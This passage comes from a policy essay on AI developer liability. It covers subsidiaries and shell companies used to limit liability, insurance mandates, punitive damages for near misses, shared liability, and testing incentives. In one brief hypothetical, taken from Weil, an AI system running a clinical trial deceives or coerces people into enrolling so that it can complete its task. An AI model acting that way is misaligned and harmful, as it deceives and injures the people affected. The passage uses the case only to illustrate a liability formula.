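Regulation can work even when a company has few assets. A regulator could require the comprehensive program before release, and the $5 billion developer could afford its $200 million cost. Shavell notes that the regulator must know which precautions to require. A company that complies may still release too many models, as it may under negligence.

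A company's legal form might also restrain it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A trust run by people with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The duty to balance interests lets directors put safety ahead of profit but leaves them much discretion.

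### How much could frontier developers pay?

In 2025, Trout asked whether leading developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most coverage a company could buy from commercial insurers. He concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, could probably do so only by raising more money, and it was uncertain whether OpenAI could pay.

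Anthropic is now much richer. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash. Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose.

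Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, put it above $2 trillion at the opening price. The share price fell by only about 13% between the open and the close, so the two reports must count the shares differently.

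A $20 billion judgment would no longer bankrupt Anthropic. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company with that much to lose would buy the comprehensive program even under strict liability. His $5 billion developer is closer in size to Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, which Trout valued at about $6 billion in 2025. Companies of that size are also the ones that may earn about as much from publishing a model as from hosting it, so limited assets could add to their other reasons for choosing a less safe release.

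Market value is a reasonable measure of what the owners of a large developer have to lose, and therefore of their incentive to be careful. Victims probably couldn't collect that much, because the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe and suppliers would also have claims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose a $200 billion judgment bankrupted the company, and suppliers claimed $400 billion for broken contracts. If victims and suppliers shared the $131 billion in proportion to their claims, victims would receive about $44 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar.

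Some plausible harms are larger still. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, about 13,000 deaths would use up Anthropic's $131 billion, and 130,000 would match its market value at the end of the first day. A pandemic engineered with a model's help could kill far more people.

The largest developers might also expect a government bailout. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Even a valuable developer would have less reason to fear bankruptcy if it counted on a bailout. Without one, its owners might still risk only a small part of their wealth if they could keep a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets.

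## Do firms move risky work into separate companies to limit liability?

Limited liability normally spares shareholders from a bankrupt company's debts, whether those shareholders are people or other companies. A parent company can therefore own a subsidiary outright, collect its profits, and leave victims with whatever the subsidiary has left.

Lawyers call this kind of division asset partitioning, a term associated with the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman. Partitioning also has ordinary uses, such as letting a bank that lends to a subsidiary check that company's finances without studying the whole group. But in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman expected a group trying to escape injury claims to create more subsidiaries than usual and put its riskiest activities in separate ones.

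In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had allegedly split his cabs among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable.

### How victims can reach the parent

Courts sometimes disregard a separate company and make its owner pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually want evidence of more than a shortage of assets, such as the owner mixing its own money with the company's. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* (1996) cites research by Robert Thompson on published veil-piercing decisions. Courts pierced the veil in about 26% of tort cases within corporate groups, compared with 31% of all tort cases.

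Those percentages cover only disputes that reached a published decision, so a company that planned its structure carefully may face lower odds of losing. LoPucki thinks such a company can nearly always win, even if it gives the subsidiary too few assets, as long as it avoids the other mistakes courts look for.

A victim can also sue the parent company for its own conduct, without piercing the veil. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. The Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable if it managed or directed the operations related to the pollution, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*.

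*Parent Corporations and Their Subsidiaries' Liabilities* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2008) describes a case with similar reasoning. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), Illinois's highest court held that the estates of two workers killed in an accident could sue their employer's parent company for negligence. Setting a subsidiary's budget is normal for an owner, but a parent can be liable if it carelessly directs how the subsidiary makes cuts to meet that budget. Likewise, an AI company that decided how its subsidiary would test and release a model could be sued over those decisions.

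### What a thinly funded subsidiary changes

Suppose the developer in the $200 billion catastrophe example puts its model in a subsidiary with $500 million in assets. With no safety program, the subsidiary has a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $10 million. The basic program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $15 million, so even the cheapest program now costs more than it saves. Expected harm is then $4 billion, compared with $2 billion when the developer had $5 billion at stake.

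This assumes the parent will never have to pay. Suppose instead that the parent could afford the full $200 billion and controls the subsidiary's safety spending. Under strict liability, how much it chooses to spend on safety depends on how likely it thinks a court is to make it pay what the subsidiary can't.

| Chance the parent must pay the rest | Safety program the group buys | Group's safety cost plus expected damages ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) |
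|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 10 | 4,000 |
| 1% | Basic | 35 | 2,000 |
| 10% | Advanced | 152 | 1,000 |
| 26% | Comprehensive | 252 | 200 |
| 100% | Comprehensive | 400 | 200 |

Even a 1% chance of having to pay makes the basic program worthwhile. At 26%, the rate in Thompson's cases, the group is as careful as it would be without a subsidiary, but its expected cost is $148 million lower. A company can therefore gain from a subsidiary without taking less care. It may still release too many models, because its expected cost leaves out part of the risk.

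### Could every company escape liability this way?

LoPucki argued that liability was dying because almost any company could make itself judgment-proof. He thought large companies had left their assets within reach of the courts mainly for convenience, since separating assets from risks required elaborate legal structures and extensive records. He argued that computers were lowering the cost of those records, and that competition would push reluctant companies to separate their assets as their rivals did.

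LoPucki also thought that scholars had underestimated subsidiaries by seeing them only as a place to put risks. A company can instead keep the risky work and move its valuable assets elsewhere. An AI developer might have one company own its chips and another rent them to run the models. In LoPucki's extreme example, Exxon sells everything it owns to investors, leases it all back, and pays the proceeds to its shareholders. It operates as before, but the victims of an oil spill would have nothing to collect.

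LoPucki had some evidence that splitting a business into separate companies affects who gets paid. He and a colleague examined 43 of the largest bankruptcy reorganizations of the 1980s. In nine, unsecured creditors recovered substantially different percentages depending on which company in the group owed them money. Lenders can protect themselves by demanding a guarantee from the parent, but a stranger injured in an accident has no chance to bargain for one beforehand.

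White, in *Corporate judgment proofing*, replied that the data showed no increase in judgment-proofing strategies. Schwarcz, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), argued that a company that sells an asset receives cash, which victims can also reach. The company becomes judgment-proof only when it pays the cash out to shareholders, which can bring taxes, bad publicity, and even personal or criminal liability. Schwarcz conceded that deals within a corporate group are more tempting, because only the controlling company needs to benefit, but thought existing law dealt with them adequately.

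Thirty years later, liability has not died, and frontier developers such as Anthropic hold enormous sums that courts could reach. But Schwarcz's point about cash is less reassuring for a new AI subsidiary, because if the parent gives it few assets at the start, the subsidiary never has to pay out cash to keep it from the courts.

### What companies did in other industries

The most cited evidence that firms move risky work into separate companies to limit liability is Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards such as toxic workplace substances, which may cause disease decades after exposure, so a small company has time to close before anyone sues. By comparing industries, they estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%.

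That estimate is a correlation across industries, and hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state laws on toxic pollution, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability still made pollution releases less frequent and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted such laws.

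Oil shipping seemed likely to follow the pattern that Ringleb and Wiggins described. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress raised the liability for spills and let states impose more. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on liability. Industry groups warned that the large oil companies would leave the shipping to companies with few assets.

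When US liability law changed, large oil companies shipped more crude themselves rather than leaving it to separate companies, according to Brooks (2002), *Liability and Organizational Choice*. About 20 of these companies carried 28.8% of domestic waterborne crude in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 67% by 1992. Large companies' tanker shipments rose by 114% in the United States in 1990. In Britain, where the law had not changed, they rose by 12% that year and fell back the next.

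The British comparison makes a worldwide change in oil shipping an unlikely explanation, but the timing is odd. Congress passed the law in August 1990, so a doubling over the whole calendar year would mean that companies had mostly acted before it passed. The large companies' share of the American tanker fleet also stayed at about 31% until 1992, then rose to 42% by 1996. Brooks gives good evidence against a shift to outside shippers, but his figures don't show how much effect the law had.

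He explains the shift with a simple model. A contractor with few assets takes less care, and the company that hires it may have to pay for some of the resulting accidents. In his example, the contractor can pay only half of the damage, and hiring it is worthwhile if the company's chance of having to cover the rest is below 70%. If the damage doubles, that threshold falls to about 57%, so higher liability can make outsourcing less attractive.

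Many of the oil companies did partition their assets within their own groups by moving their American shipping into subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Brooks's figures count shipments by subsidiaries as the companies' own. Exxon replaced Exxon Shipping with a subsidiary called Sea-River, citing the new law as one reason for the name but denying that it was trying to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers.

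Close supervision can make a contractor or subsidiary safer, but it can also expose the parent company to liability. Brooks describes a case in which Standard Oil gave a contractor safety manuals, and the court treated them as evidence that Standard Oil controlled the contractor's training. An AI company whose lawyers warned it of this risk might hesitate to send a subsidiary detailed instructions for testing a model.

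The best causal evidence comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), which studied pollution after the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable for a subsidiary's cleanup costs merely because it could control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrower test. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little elsewhere.

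Akey and Appel used this difference to compare plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, before and after the ruling. Over the next five years, where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions to the ground rose by 5–9% relative to the other plants. Efforts to reduce pollution by changing production, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15–17%. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care.

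The increase was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, as Shavell's judgment-proof model would predict. A solvent subsidiary has to pay for its own cleanup, so the parent's protection from liability matters less. The result holds only if the two groups of plants would otherwise have followed similar trends, but they are much more alike than whole industries are.

This study measured what existing subsidiaries did, so it can't show whether companies create new ones to escape liability. The 5–9% increase is far smaller than the changes in the $200 billion example, perhaps because plants still had to obey environmental regulations and had assets of their own to lose. The findings suggest that an AI company would probably cut costly precautions somewhat if it were sure it wouldn't have to pay for its subsidiary's accidents, but they give less reason to expect it to abandon safety work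 altogether.

### Why did SpaceX keep xAI separate?

In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, which would help shield SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits over X. European authorities were then investigating X over sexualized fake images that Grok had allegedly spread. A corporate lawyer told Reuters that protection from liability is "a key reason" for buying a company through a subsidiary.

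The structure also let shareholders defer tax on the SpaceX shares they received, and it avoided any requirement to repay xAI's bondholders early. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* describes one possible version of the deal that would have been tax-free and still protected SpaceX from xAI's liabilities. Because tax, debt and liability all favored a subsidiary, we can't tell from the choice how much liability mattered.

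The lawyer was also talking about liabilities that xAI already had when SpaceX bought it. Avoiding those is an ordinary precaution for a buyer, unlike releasing a dangerous model through a new company with few assets. xAI was not such a company. It had $250 billion to lose, so it would have bought the comprehensive program in the earlier example even if SpaceX could never be liable.

In May, SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing still described xAI as a subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). But the separation did not keep SpaceX out of court, as AgentUpdate, an AI news site, quotes the filing as saying that "the Company and certain subsidiaries" were defendants in several lawsuits over Grok's image features. Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026) report that SpaceX also told investors that inquiries into such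 images could lead to lawsuits, liability and lost access to some markets. They add that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI.

A victim of a harmful Grok feature could sue SpaceX but might not be able to make it pay. If Elon Musk, who controls both SpaceX and the subsidiary behind Grok, approved the feature, the victim would have to show that he did so on SpaceX's behalf. *Bestfoods* makes that difficult, because courts presume that someone who works for both a parent company and its subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary when running it.

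xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). The new name doesn't settle whether xAI remains a separate legal entity. But SpaceX put its name on a chatbot that was already the subject of lawsuits, whereas Exxon and Texaco took their names off their tankers. This suggests that distancing itself from the chatbot was not SpaceX's main concern.

A company could also release a model through a nonprofit, a university or a foreign affiliate. In 2022, for example, a research group at the University of Munich published the image generator Stable Diffusion, with computing power from the startup Stability AI. Companies have many reasons to work with universities, so such a partnership alone is not evidence of a plan to avoid lawsuits.

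Releasing a model through an affiliate could affect liability. A nonprofit affiliate might claim the EU's exemption for noncommercial open-source software, although a court could consider what the parent stood to gain. If a foreign affiliate released the model, victims with an American judgment might need a foreign court to enforce it.

### Why a shell suits open weights better than a hosted service

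A shell company has few assets or activities of its own, so it can't train a frontier model without someone else's money and chips. Its parent company could train the model and then transfer the weights to the shell. But victims could still sue the parent for careless training or testing, or for giving a dangerous model to a company that couldn't manage it safely.

A badly written strict liability law could weaken that protection. The federal oil spill law made ship owners and operators liable, but not the owners of the oil. Florida and several other states then made the oil's owners liable too. A law that made only the company releasing a model strictly liable would leave a similar gap, because victims would have to prove negligence to recover from the company that trained it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill closes this gap by also covering development and training.

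Running a hosted service through a shell company is commercially difficult. A hospital wants a supplier that can pay if the model fails and won't disappear after one lawsuit, so it may demand a guarantee from the parent company. The service also needs servers, engineers and security every day, and if the parent provides them, victims have more evidence that the parent was directly involved.

A shell company needs little more than a copy of the weights, a license and a download site to release an open-weight model. It doesn't need paying customers, because its parent can profit elsewhere, for instance by selling chips or cloud computing to people who run the model. The model would remain available even if the shell closed after the release.

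In the earlier choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights, strict liability with perfect proof led the developer to host, for a net $200 million. Suppose the developer can instead publish through a shell company with $500 million in assets. The shell has a 3% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of only $15 million, so the group nets $265 million by publishing and chooses to do so. Expected harm triples, even though victims can prove every case.

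If the group could host the model through the same shell, it would net $295 million and choose hosting. The shell therefore gives the group a reason to publish only if customers and daily operations make hosting through it impractical.

Publishing through the shell is also not worthwhile if the parent thinks it has more than about a 23% chance of paying the rest of the damages. A parent that trained the model, decided to publish it and collected the profits could hardly count on a lower chance than that, especially if its own tests had revealed the danger.

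A small laboratory has less reason to set up a shell company, because it has fewer assets to protect. Among developers that could profit from publishing their models, the strategy therefore makes the most sense for a rich seller of chips or cloud computing.

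## Can insurance, asset requirements or shared liability correct the problem of unpayable damages?

The shell company in the last example could publish a dangerous model because no law required it to own more than $500 million. A legislature could make developers show, before each release, that they can pay for serious harm. Most American states already require something similar of drivers.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

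The simplest rule bars a company from an activity unless it has a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) extends the judgment-proof model to work out the effects. The requirement keeps out the companies with the least to lose, which would take the least care. But it doesn't make the remaining companies more careful, and it shuts out some poor companies whose activity is worth its risk. The best minimum is therefore lower than the possible harm.

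Under compulsory insurance, a company with few assets can still engage in a risky activity if it buys enough coverage to make up for the assets it lacks. Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, it expects to pay only $1,000. Coverage of $500,000 costs $5,000 if the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, so the company bears more of the risk and may drop an activity that isn't worth it. Few such companies would buy the policy voluntarily, because it mostly covers damages that a court could not have collected from them.

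The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful a customer is. If the insurer can, and lowers the premium for careful customers, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $500 instead of $100. If it can't, the premium doesn't reward care, and paying it leaves the person with less to lose. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may then be worse than a plain asset requirement.

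The developer with $5 billion and a possible $200 billion catastrophe bought only the basic safety program under strict liability. Suppose a law requires developers to hold a combined $20 billion in assets and insurance. If premiums reflect the safety program, the developer's total expected cost is $210 million with the basic program and $150 million with the advanced one, so it buys the advanced one, and expected harm falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. The requirement would have to exceed $37.5 billion to make the comprehensive program worthwhile for the developer. If insurers can't tell the programs apart, the developer keeps the basic one, and the requirement's only effect is to discourage releases that would earn less than $210 million.

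A stricter rule may make sense when care affects the size of a disaster but not its likelihood, for example whether it causes $1 trillion or $5 trillion in damage. Kim and Koh show in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that it can be best in such cases to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity.

Shavell worries more about insurance requirements shutting out worthwhile individuals than worthwhile businesses, because a business can borrow against future profits to pay the premium. But a university that publishes a useful model for free has no profits to borrow against.

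Compulsory insurance would work well against the shell company. In that example, the group netted $265 million by publishing the model through the shell and $200 million by hosting it. If every release required $10 billion in assets and coverage, no matter which company made the release, publishing through the shell would cost $300 million in premiums and expected losses. The group would lose $20 million by publishing, so it would host the model instead. A requirement that applied only to companies above a certain revenue would not cover the shell.

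Insurance doesn't solve the problem of proof, however. An insurer pays only the claims that victims can prove, so it can charge little to cover a model if nobody can trace harm back to it. At the earlier proof rates, fair premiums for full coverage would be $90 million for hosting and $60 million for publishing, so the developer would still publish. Policies also usually last a year, while published weights stay in circulation, so a law would need to require publishers to buy several years of coverage in advance.

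### What happened when Texas made oil producers buy coverage

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, under which an outside company pays if the producer fails to clean up its wells. Premiums depended partly on the producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) used the state's records to measure the law's effects.

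The requirement took effect for each producer when that producer renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigned the renewal months, Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't need them yet.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that the share of producers leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points that year, from about 10%. About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth, whose exit rate barely changed. Output among the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% once the requirement applied.

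The environmental improvements were larger. Departing producers abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% in Texas after the law, or by 51% when measured against Louisiana. The blowout figures are less certain than the results for exits and output, because they come from statewide totals and Boomhower couldn't use the staggered renewal dates to estimate them.

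Some of the improvement came from the small producers with the worst records leaving and larger companies with better records taking over most of the production. Boomhower also checked whether producers had moved wells between related companies. About 1,200 of the 10,489 producers had a known link to another, and treating linked producers as one made little difference to the results.

The bonds were far too small, covering only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the list of urgent wells is still getting longer. The House Research Organization of the Texas legislature also recorded complaints in 2003 that many small producers couldn't find bonds at a reasonable price.

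A similar rule for AI would probably drive out small laboratories first, including some that would otherwise publish their weights. In Texas, little was lost when a larger company pumped the same oil, but a large AI company might not publish the model that a small laboratory would have. A developer could also avoid the rule by publishing from almost any place without it, which a driller can't do because a Texas oil field can't be moved.

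### Would insurers make AI developers safer?

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and develops safety technology. But Trout also lists cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. He thinks insurance helps most with catastrophes that injure outsiders, because companies have the least reason to prevent those on their own.

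Trout wants an AI insurance mandate that covers only catastrophes and applies only to a few major developers. A single specialized insurer would provide the coverage, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It could pay for safety research without the risk that a competing insurer would copy the results. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer could use one to meet the requirement without moving any risk outside its own corporate group.

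He expects insurance to reduce the problem of limited assets more for small developers than for large ones. By his 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion policy would add little to what they already stand to lose. An insurer might still correct a large developer's overconfidence or pay for research the developer would neglect.

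An insurer can inspect a hosted service throughout the year and demand changes, but it can do little to reduce the risk from a model once the weights are public. It would therefore probably charge more to cover open-weight releases when victims could trace harm back to them, or refuse to cover them. If coverage were compulsory and the only insurer was a mutual owned by the largest developers, those developers could block a competitor's open model by refusing to insure it.

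Commercial insurers are becoming more reluctant to cover AI. In 2025, Trout reported that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but not disasters such as failures of critical infrastructure. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers, then released optional exclusions dated January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy (Carrier Management, 2026). Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

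By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, according to a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers have gone further. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion from Berkley, and Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that such exclusions can remove coverage whenever a loss involves using or developing AI. The broker Gallagher says the standard exclusions have begun to appear in policies, according to Insurance News. Regulatory filings show that insurers want the option to exclude AI losses, but they don't show how many customers have lost coverage.

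If an insurer excludes AI claims, the developer still owes the same damages. A rich developer then has more of its own money at risk, which may make it more careful. If the developer is poor, its victims have less to collect. A hospital whose policy excludes AI might also ask its supplier for a promise to pay any claims. It could get that promise from a company that hosts a model, but probably not from one that gives the weights away.

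### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurer could pay for the worst disasters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil estimates that insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, half of Trout's figure. Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, which would make developers pay in advance for larger risks.

In one of his examples, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them become ill and sue. The system has shown that it will pursue its task by harmful means, fortunately without killing thousands. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each victim would receive on top of ordinary compensation:

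**punitive damages = N × (plaintiff's loss ÷ total small harms) × (plaintiff's elasticity ÷ average elasticity)**

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for courts to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. "Total small harms" means all the expected harm that courts can compensate. The elasticity measures how much precautions against an injury also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the danger by only 10%.

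Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so *N* is $1 billion. The model is also expected to cause $50 million in small harms, and one victim loses $5 million, a tenth of that total. If the injury has average elasticity, the victim receives a tenth of *N*, or $100 million, in punitive damages. Across all cases, the developer expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages.

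The formula is meant to stop developers from lowering their bill just by preventing small harms. If the developer halved those harms to $25 million and left the disaster as likely as before, each remaining case would carry twice the punitive damages, and the total would stay at $1 billion. But if it prevented small harms entirely, nobody could sue and it would pay nothing. Weil concedes that developers might suppress warning incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would weight elasticity heavily, so that developers gain most by preventing the injuries most closely tied to a disaster. But because the formula compares each injury with the average, a developer that hides or prevents every incident would still pay nothing.

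The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In the example, the victim receives 20 times the actual loss, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Most of the people counted in Weil's formula would be outside the case and have not yet been harmed. A legislature could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil wants, but it couldn't override these limits.

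*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that courts' estimates would vary so much that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good precautions. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, because the expected payment is what deters a developer. That holds only if the developer can pay, and one large award could bankrupt a small laboratory.

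The effect on release mode depends on which small harms courts count when they spread *N* across cases. In the earlier example, expected harm was $100 million with hosting and $300 million with publishing. Suppose those figures are now the values of *N*, because the harm is too large for ordinary damages. If courts count all small harms, including those nobody can trace, the developer expects to pay $90 million for hosting and $60 million for publishing, so it publishes. If courts count only the harms that victims can prove, the whole of *N* is charged in those cases. The developer then expects to pay $100 million for hosting and $300 million for publishing, so it hosts.

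### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making other frontier developers pay any damages that a bankrupt developer can't. The idea comes from state guaranty funds for insurance, which pay many of the claims held by a failed insurer's customers and collect the money from the surviving insurers. Each AI developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

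Under shared liability, a developer that couldn't pay its damages would still lose everything before its rivals paid anything, so its own incentives wouldn't change much. Friedman expects the rivals to make it safer. They might share safety tools, agree on common practices, or form a mutual insurer that charges careless members more.

If the $5 billion developer caused its $200 billion catastrophe, its rivals would owe $195 billion. A rival with a 20% share would pay $39 billion. Moving the developer from the basic to the comprehensive safety program would save that rival $351 million in expected payments, so it would gain even if it paid the program's extra $190 million cost alone. A rival with a 5% share would save only $88 million, so it would wait for someone else to pay. Larger rivals would also prefer to wait, and this free riding could mean that nobody buys the program unless the rivals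 have a way to divide the cost.

Rivals also need a way to find out what the developer is doing and make it change. A developer has good reason to hide its methods from competitors, and safety inspections could reveal them. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. But companies that meet to agree on safe release dates could also agree to release less and charge more, or use safety as an excuse to exclude newcomers.

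Careful companies could pay for careless ones. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure but are poor indicators of how careful a company is, so a cautious large developer might owe far more than a reckless small one. Friedman accepts some of this because it gives the cautious company a reason to put pressure on the reckless one. He also acknowledges that sharing liability does nothing if courts seldom find anyone liable. The group would therefore pay little for harm done by untraceable open models, even if the harm was severe.

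Revenue is an especially poor test of which open-weight developers should belong to a shared-liability group. A nonprofit that gives away a dangerous model might have no AI revenue at all, and a chip seller that gives one away might report the resulting profits as chip sales. If membership depended on revenue, a developer could leave the group by publishing its models. Lawmakers could instead base membership on a model's abilities or training and charge a larger share for open-weight releases, with an exception for models that add little to what people can already download.

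### Nuclear power and a government insurer

American nuclear power already combines compulsory insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, the operator of each large reactor must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed limit, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

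Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them reduce their activity.

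He points out that nuclear insurers employ specialist engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with operators. The operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's top executives lost their jobs.

This is encouraging for Friedman's proposal, but the timing weakens the case. Congress introduced shared payments in 1975, and the operators founded the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Each operator's share was small at first, so larger shares might have worked sooner. The operators also faced a strict federal regulator, so it is hard to tell how much the insurance contributed.

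Making one party liable is easier for a reactor, which has one licensed operator, than for a published model that thousands of people can alter. If only the original developer were liable, someone who removed the model's safeguards would owe nothing. If that developer were a shell company or out of reach abroad, victims would have nobody else to sue. An AI version of this rule would need to keep other parties liable in those cases, even though this would make insurance more expensive.

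Trout proposes a compulsory government program for risks that no private insurer could cover. Anyone who used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each training run. Experts, including developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. The government would spend the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that more developers supported.

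The fee works even for disasters that would leave no court to award damages, because developers pay before anything goes wrong. It also applies to nonprofits and shell companies that train models. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He criticizes the old government fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum output. Operators therefore had no reason to run their plants more carefully. But a fee based on computing power has a similar weakness unless the government also adjusts it for each developer's precautions.

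Such a fee would also be the same whether the developer hosted the model or published it, so in the example with poor proof, the developer would still earn $10 million more by publishing. A second charge at release, equal to the expected harm, would be $100 million for hosting and $300 million for publishing. If it replaced ordinary damages for those harms, hosting would net $200 million and publishing would lose $20 million, whether or not victims could trace the harm. The government would have to estimate both risks well. The charge would also discourage an open release that was worth its risk, unless the government gave the publisher credit for benefits to outsiders. In this example, those benefits would have to exceed $220 million for publishing to be better than hosting.

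An American corporate group might try to avoid the charges by training or publishing through a foreign affiliate. A law could prevent this by covering every company the group controls. An unrelated foreign developer that gives its weights away is much harder to reach. Lawmakers could forbid American cloud companies from hosting that developer's model until someone had paid for coverage, much as operators of large ships must prove they can pay for an oil spill before entering American ports. The scheme would still not cover people who downloaded the weights and ran them on their own computers.

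## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers test less and disclose less?

A government that charged developers for risky releases would have to estimate the risks, and much of the evidence would come from tests that developers choose to run. Lawsuits can discourage those tests, because a test that finds a danger also leaves a record of it. Ramakrishnan explains that plaintiffs can use the record to help prove causation. They can also use it to show that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A developer may therefore prefer strategic ignorance, choosing not to learn about a risk because the knowledge would hurt its case in court.

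### A test that is worth running but doesn't pay

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of harm to outsiders. A $5 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $60 million. The developer might fix it by training the model further, or by hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

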